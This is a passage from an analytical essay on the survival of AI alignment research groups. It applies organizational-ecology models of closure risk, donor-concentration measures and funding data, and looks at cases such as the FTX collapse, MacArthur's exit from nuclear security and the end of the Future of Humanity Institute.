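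Both explanations could easily apply to an alignment group. A group with a two-year grant is unlikely to close in its first year, whatever its quality. The grant then ends at about the time funders first have results to judge. If many groups close in their third year, it would be hard to tell whether they closed because the grant ran out or because their results were poor.

In the MBA sample, independent startups also had an exit rate 1.57 times that of firms built on an existing business, after accounting for how much money the firms had. Each additional kind of innovation that a firm attempted, such as a new product or a new way of distributing it, raised the rate by about a quarter. Most independent alignment groups are doing something new without a parent organization, so they would have higher exit rates on both counts if these findings apply to them.

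### Weak groups close first

The closure rate could fall as organizations age even if none of them becomes safer, because weaker ones tend to close first. For example, 100 new groups might include 50 weak ones, each with a constant 20% chance of closing every year, and 50 strong ones, each with a constant 2% chance.

| Years since founding | Weak groups as a share of survivors | Average hazard over the next year |
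|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% |

The groups learned nothing in ten years, but most of the weak ones closed. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that groups learn a great deal in that time.

If a funder kept every group open for its first two years and then stopped, the hazard in the third year would be 11% instead of 9.2%, because the weak groups would still be there and would begin to close as soon as the support ended.

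Sorting can also reproduce real data quite well. If 35% of new organizations had a constant 13% chance of closing each year and the rest had a 1% chance, the average hazard would be 5.2% in the first year, 3.9% in the fifth and 2.7% in the tenth. Yang and Aldrich's 2012 review, *Out of sight but not out of mind*, gives almost the same hazards for voluntary social service organizations (5.2%, 3.7% and 2.7%). But gradual learning could produce the same curve, so even an accurate curve of closures by age can't show whether sorting was the cause.

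Researchers have tried to separate the effect of age from differences in strength between organizations. One way is to measure everything that might make an organization strong and see whether age still matters, but nobody can measure everything. Another is to include unmeasured differences in the statistical model. Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan did this in 1988 and still found that the risk of closing fell with age. But the researcher has to assume how the unmeasured differences are distributed, and another assumption might give a different answer.

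Ruef takes the sorting argument further, suggesting that hidden differences in founders' money, in what they did to set up the organization and in how well it adapted to changes in its surroundings could account for all the usual age patterns, including the honeymoon and the higher death rates of some very old organizations.

*Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes between 1609 and 1965, gives better evidence that aging itself affects the risk of closing. It tests several explanations together, each of which implies a different pattern of risk with age, and it separates a commune's age from the age of the design it followed. The results strongly support both a benefit from maturing and a decline in old age. Communes also benefited as their type of design became more established. Communes are an odd comparison for research groups, but they show that these effects occur outside ordinary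 business.

The independent AI safety lab is itself a fairly new kind of organization, and some of these labs' risk of closing may come from that newness. If so, a lab's own experience would not remove that risk, but the risk would fall for all such labs as donors, universities and job applicants got used to them.

### Closing by bad luck

Organizations may also differ only in luck. In a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal, each organization has a stock of capital that rises and falls by chance each year, and it closes when the stock reaches zero. Levinthal showed that this random walk can produce both the honeymoon and the long decline in closure rates.

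To restate the model in terms of grants, suppose that every six months a group has a 50% chance of winning a grant that covers 12 months of spending. Since the group also spends six months of funding in that time, its runway either grows or shrinks by six months. All groups are equally good, and none ever improves. The table compares groups that start with 6 months of runway to groups that start with 18.

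| | Starting with 6 months | Starting with 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in year 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Hazard in year 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hazard in year 3 | 17% | 11% |
| Hazard in year 5 | 10% | 8% |
| Hazard in year 10 | 5% | 4% |
| Still open after ten years | 18% | 50% |

Groups with little money are most likely to close when they are new (the "liability of newness"). Groups with more money have a low risk at first (the "honeymoon"), which then climbs to an "adolescent peak". In both cases the risk later falls because the surviving groups tend to be those that were lucky early and built up reserves. Age itself does not protect them, so a ten-year-old group that lost its reserves would be in exactly as much danger as a new one with the same runway.

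Gaël Le Mens, Hannan and László Pólos extended the random walk in 2011 to include learning and the conditions at founding. Learning matters because an organization that gets better at its work will tend to gain capital instead of drifting at random. In the grant example, let *p* be the chance of winning each grant and *k* the starting runway, counted in six-month units. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the group will ever close is

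((1 − p) / p)^k

In this model, every group with an even chance of raising more money eventually closes, and more starting money only delays the closure. If a group succeeds 60% of the time, its chance of ever closing is 67% with 6 months of runway and 30% with 18 months, so an extra year of starting money would permanently keep open more than a third of such groups. Early money has a lasting benefit only if the group's chance of raising more is already better than even, or will be by the time the money runs out.

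The model also treats each grant decision as independent. If funders copy one another, bad luck does more damage than the table suggests.

### Crowding

An organization's survival may also depend on how many others of its kind exist, an idea that sociologists call density dependence. Hannan proposed in 1986 that when a kind of organization is rare, each new one makes the kind more familiar and acceptable, so death rates fall. Once there are many, he argued, they compete for the same money, staff and customers, and death rates rise.

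Carroll and Hannan added in 1990 that being founded in a crowded year may permanently harm an organization. Such organizations have to use all their resources to survive and never build good routines. They also have to settle for whatever the established organizations have left, such as a small or unprofitable specialty, and then become committed to it. They would therefore close at higher rates than organizations founded in less crowded years, even decades later.

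Singh and Lumsden call the evidence for the basic theory strong, citing studies of labor unions and breweries. The evidence is weaker for voluntary social service organizations, which are more relevant here. A study of them from 1970 to 1982 did not find the pattern the theory predicts. Carroll and Hannan replied that such studies miss a population's early years, when growth in the number of organizations should help them survive. Singh and Lumsden think this is partly right, but it cannot explain why the later effect of numbers also differed from the prediction. They also note that the usual method counts every organization equally, so a tiny brewery is assumed to add as much competition as a huge one.

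Simply counting organizations would be a poor way to measure crowding in alignment, because three new groups of four people each compete for researchers much less than one large AI company does. Crowding also depends on how much money there is. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, two thirds of the AIDS organizations that Chambré and Fatt studied started between 1986 and 1990, when public alarm was growing and large amounts of government money were arriving. New groups and new money often come together like this, and crowding may start to hurt the groups only when the money stops growing.

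The alignment groups that started in 2024, the busiest year in the LessWrong dataset, could be a test of Carroll and Hannan's theory. If it is right, these groups will close more often at every age than those that started in 2018. But funding has also grown since 2018, so the prediction could fail because there was enough money for everyone.

### Predictions for a two-year-old alignment group

The explanations imply different prospects for a five-person group whose first grant is about to run out, and some of these differences can be checked.

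| Explanation | Its prospects at age two | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | Risk is falling as the team learns and outsiders come to know it | Groups that received early help keep a lower closure rate after the help ends |
| Adolescence | Risk is about to rise | Closures bunch around the end of the first grant |
| Smallness | Risk stays high for as long as the group stays small | Among groups of the same age, size predicts closure several years ahead |
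| Sorting | Risk depends on quality, which two years of survival barely reveal | Groups that received early help close soon after it ends |
| Random walk | Risk depends on runway | Among groups with the same runway, age makes no difference |
| Crowding | Risk depends partly on how many groups started in the same year | Groups from busy years close more often at every age |

Existing lists of alignment groups contain too little data to distinguish between these explanations. McAleese's list records only one closure among young groups and doesn't include runway. A funder's files would be more useful, since applications usually give the team's size, budget and money in hand. A researcher who added the date of each closure could check whether runway predicts closure better than age does.

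Funders choose whom to help, which makes it harder to tell whether young groups close more often because they are new or because the weak ones close early. If groups that received generous early grants last longer, the grants may have helped, or the funders may have picked well. A fairer comparison would be between groups that only just won a grant and groups that only just missed one, since these are probably about equally good. If, after the grant ends, the winners close at the same low rate as other established groups, the early years were the dangerous ones. If they start closing quickly, the grant had only kept weak groups open for longer.

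The field is too small for this to work well. Suppose early help halves the closure rate from 5% to 2.5% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a study with equal numbers of helped and unhelped groups would need about 65 closures, which would take roughly 1,700 organization-years to observe. A field of 70 groups would take about 25 years to provide that much data, even if every group were close enough to the funding line to be included. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by adding small research charities from other fields, but they would have to assume that early help works in much the same way there.

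## What dependence on a few donors does to survival

Charities with several types of income close somewhat less often than charities with only one. Researchers know much less about groups that rely entirely on grants and get most of them from a single funder, as many alignment groups probably do. The larger risk is to the field as a whole, because groups that share a funder may all survive for years and then close at the same time. A closure rate calculated before then would not reflect this risk.

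### Measuring donor concentration

Donor concentration is the degree to which income comes from a few sources. Researchers usually measure it with the Herfindahl index, which economists devised for industries where a few firms make most of the sales. To calculate it, take each donor's share of the group's income, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose a group gets 80% of its income from one donor and 5% from each of four others. Its index is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.65. The four small donors together add only 0.01, because squaring gives large shares much more weight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same index, which here is about 1.5 rather than the actual five.

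| Where the income comes from | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal donors | Income lost if the largest donor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |
| One donor at 80%, four at 5% | 0.65 | 1.5 | 80% |
| Five equal donors | 0.20 | 5 | 20% |
| Twenty equal donors | 0.05 | 20 | 5% |

Calculating the index requires knowing how much each donor gave, as well as who the donors are. A group that thanks five supporters on its website could have an index anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 1.

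The answer also depends on what counts as a separate source. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, give the example of two organizations that each get $100 from three sources. One gets $1, $49 and $50, for an index of 0.49. The other gets $25, $25 and $50, for an index of 0.375. If a researcher combines the first two sources, both organizations score 0.5.

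American tax data often combine gifts from individuals, foundation grants and government grants under "contributions". An alignment group with one donor would look as concentrated as one with fifty, because all their income is of one type. Most studies of diversification use data like these, so they can show whether a charity benefits from selling services or owning investments as well as raising donations, but not whether it benefits from having more donors.

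### The power of a large donor

According to resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, if an organization can't do without someone's money, that person gains power over what it does. Organizations therefore try to find other sources of money or to make themselves useful to the people they depend on.

A donor who provides 80% of a group's income can influence its work as well as force it to close by withdrawing. If that donor loses interest in one line of research, the group may switch to another to keep the grant. A count of closures would miss this, and a count of changes of mission might too, because the group could describe the switch as its own idea. The theory also suggests that a group that tests AI models would find it harder to publish an embarrassing result about a company that funded most of the group's salaries.

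Having more donors gives a group more freedom but also more work. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, every revenue source takes time, money and attention. For example, if each funder's applications and reports take one person four weeks a year, a five-person group with five funders would spend 20 of its roughly 250 working weeks on them, or 8%. With twenty funders, it would spend almost a third.

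A new source of funding can also drive away an old one. The article describes a mental health agency whose potential donors see its government contracts and decide it has enough money. A small donor could easily think the same about an alignment group that has just announced a large grant.

### Steady income and the risk of closing

In 1991, Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four warning signs that a charity would have to cut its services after a financial shock: few sources of income, little net worth, small surpluses and low administrative costs. They measured how concentrated a charity's income was with the Herfindahl index, which was new to research on nonprofits. They included low administrative costs because a charity that spends very little on administration has little to cut except its programs.

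Later researchers tested whether these plausible signs of weakness predicted closure. In a 2001 study of arts organizations, which Lu and colleagues review, Hager found that the mix of income helped to predict closure only for certain types of arts organization. Henson found that total assets and the return on them had the greatest effect on survival. Neither net worth relative to assets nor runway, the number of months of spending a nonprofit could cover, had a clear effect. This suggests that runway is not decisive, but Henson's failure rate is so low that the data probably omit many closures.

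Most later studies look at volatility, meaning how much a charity's income fluctuates. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that charities with a more even mix of earned income, investments and contributions had steadier revenue. The study used records of almost 300,000 nonprofits from 1991 to 2003, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. It measured volatility by how far each year's revenue strayed from the charity's own trend, so an unexpectedly large grant raises volatility just as losing one does.

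Steady income does not always mean a low risk of closing. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, donors decide independently, and a group closes if it loses more than half its income.

| | One donor | Five equal donors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing any income this year | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of closing this year | 10% | 0.9% |

The group with one donor has fewer bad years but is more than ten times as likely to close. Researchers who study volatility can easily miss this, because a closed charity stops filing tax returns. The one-donor groups that remain in the data are those whose donor stayed, so their income looks very steady.

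The advantage of having five donors disappears if they all leave together, and both groups then have a 10% chance of closing. The Center for AI Policy described something similar, with several donors turning it down in the same year.

Other studies have not always found that a wider mix of sources makes income steadier. Chikoto and colleagues studied 103,701 American nonprofits and found no link between diversification and volatility, whether they divided income into three, four, seven or thirteen types. The charities in their data most like alignment groups are those whose variety came mainly from different kinds of donation, such as direct gifts, government grants and fundraising events. For these charities, more detailed measures again showed no benefit from diversification. Among charities with several kinds of earned income, a wider mix went with more volatile revenue.

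Mayer, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility*, also concluded that the benefit of diversifying revenue should not be taken for granted. They started from portfolio theory, which suggests that spreading money across investments lowers risk but also expected return.

Charities with more concentrated income may grow faster. Chikoto and Neely reported this in 2014, and Chikoto and colleagues found the same in their larger study. Among charities that relied on several kinds of donation, those with the most concentrated income grew about 16 percentage points more over five years than those with the most even mix. For a more typical difference in the mix, the gap would be about four percentage points, in a sample where the median charity grew by 25%.

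Survivorship bias may explain part of this advantage. To measure growth from 1998 to 2003, the researchers needed charities that still had revenue in 2003, so a charity that lost its main source of income and closed in 2001 could not bring down the average. Donors may also have chosen charities that were already about to expand. If a foundation gives such a charity a large grant, its income becomes concentrated, but the concentration may have little to do with its growth.

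Hung and Hager combined the results of decades of this research in a 2019 meta-analysis. In their summary for Nonprofit Quarterly, they called the findings messy and conflicting. Diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. One reason is that "financial health" can mean growth, reserves, stable revenue or survival, and a strategy that is good for one may be bad for another. The more recent *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification harmed the finances of 11,335 emergency nonprofits between 2003 and 2020.

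The evidence on volatility therefore gives an alignment group little reason to seek a dozen funders just to steady its income. The reason to have more than one is that losing a funder is then less likely to force the group to close.

### What studies of actual closures found

In the largest study of closures, charities with more varied income were less likely to close. Lu and colleagues scored American charities on how evenly their income was split among contributions, fees for services, investments and everything else. A score of 0 meant that all income was of one type, and a score of 1 meant an even split. After accounting for age, assets, debt and other factors, they found that charities with a score of 1 had a hazard rate of closure about 40% lower than those with a score of 0.

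Few charities split their income almost evenly among all four types. A charity with half its income from donations and half from fees would score 0.67, which corresponds to a hazard about 29% lower than with one type of income. If a charity with one type had a 3% chance of closing in a year, this one's chance would be about 2.1%.

The income mix itself may not cause the difference, because a well-run charity finds it easier both to attract new kinds of income and to stay open. Lu and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Charities that got most of their income from fees were only 6% less likely to dissolve than others, so selling services does not by itself explain the difference.

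Smaller studies have had mixed results. Lu and colleagues cite one from 1994 in which charities that dissolved had fewer sources of income than those that survived, and one from Montreal in which organizations that combined sources lasted longer. But a 2010 study of community-based organizations found no significant advantage in the long run.

The type of income may matter more than the number of types. In their 2004 analysis of the Minneapolis-St Paul panel, Hager and colleagues found that nonprofits with government funding closed at about 2.5 times the rate of others, while those that relied on donations had a lower risk of closing. The analysis included only 31 closures, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The lower risk may not apply to alignment groups that depend on a few donors, because an ordinary charity's donations often come from hundreds of people, who are unlikely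 to all stop giving in the same year.

*Government funding and the location of charities* (Devlin and Tian, 2026) found the opposite pattern across areas of Canada between 1990 and 2021. When the share of an area's charities without government funding rose by one percentage point, the number of charities that closed or otherwise left the register the next year was about 1% higher. If this estimate is extrapolated, an area where no charity had government funding would lose about 2.6 times as many charities as one where all did, which is almost the reverse of the Minneapolis result. No real area changes that much, so the 2.6 figure is useful only for comparing the two studies.

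The Canadian study compares areas rather than individual charities, so the charities that left may not have been the ones without funding. It found no link between exits and the share of unfunded charities in the same year, which would make sense if charities lived on their savings for some months after losing a grant.

Both results could be correct. Government grants may keep a charity open while they last, but leave it with staff and programs that nobody else will pay for when they end. An election or a budget cut can end many grants at once, however well the charities have used them. Whether government funding appears to protect or endanger charities would then depend on whether it was growing or being cut during the period studied.

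### Why a base rate can miss the largest risk

Suppose a field has 60 groups, each with a 10% chance of closing in any given year. About six will close per year on average, whether their risks are separate or shared, but the number will vary much more from year to year if the risks are shared.

If 60 groups each have a separate 10% chance of closing in a year, the field will usually lose between two and eleven of them. If one funder supports all 60 and has a 10% chance of leaving that year, the field has a 90% chance of losing none of them and a 10% chance of losing them all.

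A mixture of shared and separate risks is more realistic. In the last row of this table, the shared funder has a 5% chance of leaving each year. If it stays, each group still has about a 5% chance of closing for reasons of its own, which brings each group's total risk to 10%.

| How the 60 groups share their risk | Average closures per year | Chance of no closures | Chance of 20 or more closures |
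|---|---|---|---|
| All risks separate | 6 | 0.2% | Under one in a million |
| One funder whose exit closes every group | 6 | 90% | 10% |
| Half the risk shared, half separate | 6 | 4% | 5% |

With the mixture, an observer would see about three closures in a typical year and conclude that the hazard rate was 5%. The true rate is 10%, but half of it comes from an event that has not happened yet and has a 60% chance of not happening in any ten-year period.

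Dependence on a few donors affects the closure rates for alignment groups, including the 1.1% a year from McAleese's list. The 95% interval around that figure assumes that groups close independently. The list's 277 organization-years provide a fair amount of data about risks that each group faces separately. But for the risk that a dominant funder leaves, each calendar year is a single observation, no matter how many groups the list includes.

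Coefficient Giving, for instance, has funded the field since 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy. If its chance of leaving had been the same every year, 11 years without an exit would rule out only annual chances above about 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true risk is probably much lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from what people know about the funder, not from closure statistics.

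A recession can have a similar effect on charities that have nothing else in common. In *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (2025), Choi followed American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. A wider mix of income made revenue less volatile in normal years, but the benefit shrank in the recession that began in 2008, when most kinds of income were under strain at once. For arts organizations and some others, the benefit disappeared during the recession, and a wider mix was associated with less stable income in the years that followed. Investment income made revenue more volatile, while government grants and fees for services held up better.

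### Who pays for alignment research

Philanthropists paid for almost all independent work on AI safety until about 2023. Governments and venture capitalists have since become large funders as well. Publicly itemized grants from the field's early years to mid-2026 come to about $764 million, and the largest sources are quite close in size:

| Funder | Itemized AI safety grants and programs | Share of the total |
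|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $177 million | 23% |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | 21% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million | 19% |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | 10% |
| All others | About $210 million | 27% |

The Herfindahl index for all the funders is about 0.15, equivalent to nearly seven equal funders. This probably makes funding look more evenly spread than it is, because the itemized grants leave out much of Coefficient Giving's recent spending. By Manifund's count, it gave $409 million in 2025, more than the roughly $339 million that governments account for over the whole period. No other funder gave more than $60 million that year. Even if five others had each given that much, the index for 2025 would be about 0.37, equivalent to fewer than three equal funders.

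The two counts also define AI safety differently. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical research alone fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. Its giving was just as uneven earlier, when a single $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of its $43.2 million total for 2017. A group that depends on one funder is exposed to swings like these even if the funder stays in the field.

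Coefficient Giving used to rely mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but it has tried to bring in more donors by opening its 13 funds to others. This reduces the risk from one family changing its mind or losing its money. It does less about the risk that the staff who assess grants will misjudge a group, because the new donors will rely on the same staff.

Only part of the government money in these totals could replace donations to small nonprofits. Much of the British figure is the budget of the AI Security Institute, which has its own researchers to pay. Governments also have their own priorities. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. The British one replaced it with "security" and now puts more emphasis on cyberattacks. A group that had relied on either institute might have had to change its work to fit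 the new priorities.

Some lines of research depend heavily on governments, though the field as a whole does not. Almost all the itemized grants for evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities, came in 2024 and 2025. About $76 million of the $97 million came from public bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Budget cuts by a few governments could therefore hurt several evaluation groups at once, while barely affecting groups that study interpretability.

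Venture capitalists have put about $268 million into five safety and security startups. Two thirds of it went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which sell protection against attacks on AI systems. The rest went to Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and Gray Swan AI. A nonprofit can't sell shares to investors, and a company that does has to make something customers will buy. This money spreads the field's risk by supporting different groups, but it won't rescue the existing nonprofits if their donors leave.

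The largest new source of funding may be people who own part of the AI companies. Alexander Berger estimated $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, assuming that both OpenAI and Anthropic would go public. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion, initially to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. If 1% of either sum went to alignment research, that would be at least $250 million.

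More donors of this kind would lower the field's index but might not make its funding more secure, because a fall in the value of AI companies could hurt many of them at once. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested early in Anthropic, so their giving might shrink at the same time as that of Anthropic's staff. For some purposes, it makes sense to count three such donors to a group as one.

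The new donors also renew the problem of donors' power over the groups they fund. Some alignment groups test or criticize the products of the companies that made these donors rich. This can matter even if no donor makes a threat, because a group's leaders know which projects might put the next grant at risk.

### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost one large funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund started making grants in February 2022 with money from FTX's founders. It announced about $160 million for several causes, including AI safety. By August, it had given $18.7 million to named AI safety projects, and the total is about $32 million by an estimate that includes other grants. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed.

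Some recipients also had to worry about money they had already received. American bankruptcy law sometimes lets a failed company's creditors recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and the fund had made all its grants in that time. Some of the grants had to be paid back. A careful group might therefore have been unable to spend money in its bank account, which would have shortened its runway just when it needed to look for a new donor.

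The collapse was also a fairly good test of survival, because Thomas and Eli had finished their list of alignment groups three months earlier. Two groups on the list later closed, but neither did so before 2024. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford had barred from raising funds long before the collapse. McAleese's longer list has no closures in 2022 or 2023 either.

Redwood Research survived FTX's collapse with support from another large donor. FTX gave it $6.6 million in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year. If those were its only donors, its Herfindahl index was about 0.53, close to the 0.5 of a group with two equal donors. Its recorded grants from the two funders fell by more than two thirds in 2023, to $5.3 million, all from Open Philanthropy, but it was still doing alignment research in 2026.

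Most of the damage may have gone uncounted. Lists of organizations leave out researchers living on small personal grants and groups that FTX's money would have helped to start. Groups that lost FTX's support also had to apply elsewhere, so the remaining funders had more applicants. That may be part of why the Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money, which contributed to the end of AI Safety Support.

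FTX also supplied a fairly small share of the field's funding. The $18.7 million was about 8% of all itemized grants in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy could still support groups it thought worth saving, and large government programs began the following year. The collapse is good evidence that alignment groups can survive losing a secondary funder while other funding is growing, but weak evidence about what happens if they lose the main one.

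### When MacArthur left nuclear security

Nuclear security is a closer comparison. The MacArthur Foundation had supplied roughly half the private money for work on preventing nuclear war and keeping weapons material out of the wrong hands. In 2021 it announced it would leave the field, after an outside evaluation cast doubt on whether its strategy could reach its main goal.

MacArthur was judging its whole strategy, so an excellent research group faced the same loss as a poor one. Coefficient Giving's grantees could be affected in the same way if it changed its mind about alignment, especially if it decided that a whole line of research was unlikely to succeed.

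But MacArthur left slowly. Its last round of grants supported groups through 2023, which gave them two or three years to find other money or shrink. Other funders stayed, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The best-known organizations, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Arms Control Association and Ploughshares, were all still operating in 2025. As with alignment, the survival of well-known groups is weak evidence about what happened to small projects, and a surviving group may have cut much of its research.

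The notice period probably made a large difference. A group with six months of runway can't replace half its income if the money stops immediately, but it may be able to if the grants continue for two more years. FTX gave no notice, though it supplied a much smaller share of its field's money.

No funder as large as MacArthur has yet left alignment as quickly as FTX did. In the example with five other funders giving $60 million each, the field would lose 58% of its grant money if Coefficient Giving left. To replace it, the other five would have to more than double their giving before the groups' savings ran out.

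## What is lost when a group closes or changes its mission

When a group closes, the field loses only the work that its staff and money will not go on to do elsewhere. Papers, published code and ideas outlast the group, and many staff find other jobs in the field. But a team that has learned to work together breaks up, and its trainees lose their supervisors. Its unfinished results may never be written up, and its name no longer helps anyone get a meeting with a donor or an official.

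For a rough estimate of the loss, suppose that when a five-person group closes, one person leaves the field and the other four each lose six months finding new jobs and settling in. Over three years, the field loses three person-years from the one who left and two from the others, which together equal one year of the group's work. If every closure caused this much loss, a field in which 5% of groups closed each year would lose about 5% of its research to closures. The loss would be larger if the team did better work together than its members do apart, and smaller if the group's unspent money paid for good research elsewhere.

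In 2010 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that after 112 eminent scientists died early and unexpectedly, their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Fabian Waldinger found no such drop among scientists who stayed at German universities after the Nazi government dismissed many of their department colleagues in 1933. Losing a collaborator may therefore do more harm than losing another colleague in the same department, and in a group of five, nearly everyone is a collaborator. However, the scientists in both studies kept their own jobs, so the results don't include the disruption of finding a new one.

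### Closing because the work is done

Hager and colleagues collected accounts of nonprofit closures in Minneapolis-St Paul for *Tales from the Grave* (1996), and about a fifth of the closed organizations named success as a reason. Most explanations of closure involve something going wrong. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2008) lists newness, small size, fading commitment and internal conflict among the causes that theorists have proposed.

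That is at most seven or eight organizations, since only 37 in the panel closed outright. Former leaders would also rather report a success than a failure. But according to Searing, Hager later compared eight explanations for the 37 closures and found support for completed missions, as well as for youth, small size and a shortage of local resources. A 2008 study of 41 closed charities in Madrid also found that some organizations close because they have done what they set out to do.

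Alignment research is far from finished, but a particular line of work can grow until it no longer needs a specialist group. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers, began as safety research and became a standard way to train commercial chatbots. In the LessWrong dataset, the number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A group founded to develop the method could have closed as it spread with little loss, even though the method has not solved alignment.

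According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) looked for neglected questions, showed that progress on them was possible, and then tried to hand them over to others. For example, FHI worked with the reinsurer Amlin on the danger of a whole industry relying on the same flawed catastrophe models. The project produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015, and another Oxford collaboration then took over the research.

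### Groups that lie dormant or come back

Some closures are temporary. Of the eight small nonprofits Searing studied, one regained its tax exemption with the support of its members, who were its only source of income. Another reincarnated and stayed on good terms with its successors, which preserved much of the original group's network.

The only one of the eight groups that had clearly closed had the largest paid staff and the most satisfied clients, but also severe internal conflict. Its clients lost something they valued, and their approval had not been enough to keep it open. Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, but paid groups may be harder to revive because employees need another salary within weeks, while volunteers can stop meeting for a year and then start again.

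Most alignment groups have salaries to pay, so one that goes dormant, such as the Center for AI Policy, can keep its name, website and bank account but probably not its team.

Attachment to the old organization can help or hinder a revival. Searing cites a 2011 study of six large companies, which found that established ways of working and a strong shared identity were key to their revival. But a 1987 study of smaller, newer firms found that people who clung to the old organization were less able to form another. An alignment team could face the same problem if its members tried to rebuild a research program that funders had rejected.

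### The risk in changing mission

An organization that changes its mission instead of closing may be more likely to close later. In Hannan and Freeman's structural inertia theory, settled routines and outside trust help old organizations survive, and a new mission can destroy both. The liability of newness then returns, because staff have to learn new jobs and find new supporters, much as they would in a new organization.

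According to the theory, changes to an organization's core, such as its purpose, are especially dangerous, but peripheral changes, such as a move to a bigger office, are not.

Singh and colleagues put the yearly risk of closing for social service organizations at 5.2% when new and 2.7% at age ten. By these rates, if a change of mission completely reset a ten-year-old organization's risk to that of a new one, its chance of closing within five years would rise from about 13% to about 20%. After ten years, it would be about 10% less likely to be open than if it had not changed. The change would therefore be worth the risk if the new mission were even moderately more useful than the old one.

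In 1993 Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the theory on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failing, and the extra risk then faded. The size of the effect depended on the newspaper's age when it changed. A change also made another of the same type more likely, though this effect faded too.

Studies like this usually include one term for whether an organization has changed and another for how long ago. In a simple version, the change multiplies the hazard by

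exp(a − bT)

where T is the number of years since the change, a is the size of the initial shock and b is how quickly it fades. If a is 0.69 and b is 0.14, the hazard doubles at first, is still about 50% higher after two years and returns to normal after five. Beyond that, it is lower than it would have been without the change, as one would expect if the new mission suited the times better.

Other studies had different results. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, cite three that found short-term harm, including the one on Finnish newspapers, and three that found the opposite. Singh and colleagues had found that most changes inside Toronto's social service organizations were unrelated to their death rates. In 1992 Heather Haveman reported that change could help Californian savings and loan associations survive if it responded to an upheaval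 in their industry and built on their existing skills.

One reason for the disagreement is that organizations do not change at random. Suppose a field has 50 strong groups that close at 2% a year and 50 weak ones that close at 10%, and half of the weak ones change their mission. Even if the change has no effect, the groups that changed will close at 10% a year and the rest at about 4.7%, so the change will seem to have doubled the risk. If strong groups had changed instead, the change would seem to protect them.

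Beck and colleagues reduce this bias for outcomes that can be measured every year, such as growth, by comparing each organization with itself before and after a change. This removes any lasting difference in quality between organizations. In four datasets, including one of 1,380 new firms in and around Munich, the method gave very different results from the usual ones. But it doesn't work for closures, because an organization closes only once. The evidence that changes of mission cause closures is therefore weaker than the size of the newspaper study suggests.

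The same bias may explain why one change seems to lead to another. An organization that has changed three times may just be prone to change. For example, MIRI's first change of direction may not have caused its later ones.

Alignment groups change mission at least as often as they close, and the penalty for changing is probably smaller for them than the theory implies. Most are too young to have gained much of the protection that comes with age. Research funders also expect plans to change when results come in. AI is changing so quickly that a group keeping its original plan may end up studying systems that nobody uses any more.

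Haveman's result suggests that some changes are safer than others. When Redwood Research moved from interpretability to AI control, its staff could still use their experience running experiments on AI models. MIRI's move from mathematics to public communication required very different skills, although it had done outreach before 2013.

Nobody will be able to test this on alignment groups for a long time. Only five groups on the 2022 list changed their mission or main line of research. Over three years, the expected number of closures among them is 0.4 at an annual hazard of 2.7% and 0.8 at 5.2%. Either rate would probably produce no closures or one.

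A change of mission can also harm a particular line of research more than a closure would. If a group closes, its researchers can take the work elsewhere and its donors can fund someone else to do it, but if it changes its mission, its name and savings go to the new work, and some of its researchers may stay too. MIRI's main subject had been agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-makers. But the LessWrong dataset shows activity in this area already declining after 2021, three years before MIRI's latest change.

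### Where FHI's people and work went

People who think closures do little harm often say that the staff and ideas carry on. FHI is a useful test of this claim because former staff and a journalist have described its end in detail. It had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and worked on much more than AI.

| FHI's work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI governance | The team, FHI's largest, left in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI |
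| Technical AI safety | Researchers moved to AI companies and startups |
| Surveys of AI experts | AI Impacts grew out of this work, and new surveys followed in 2022 and 2023 |
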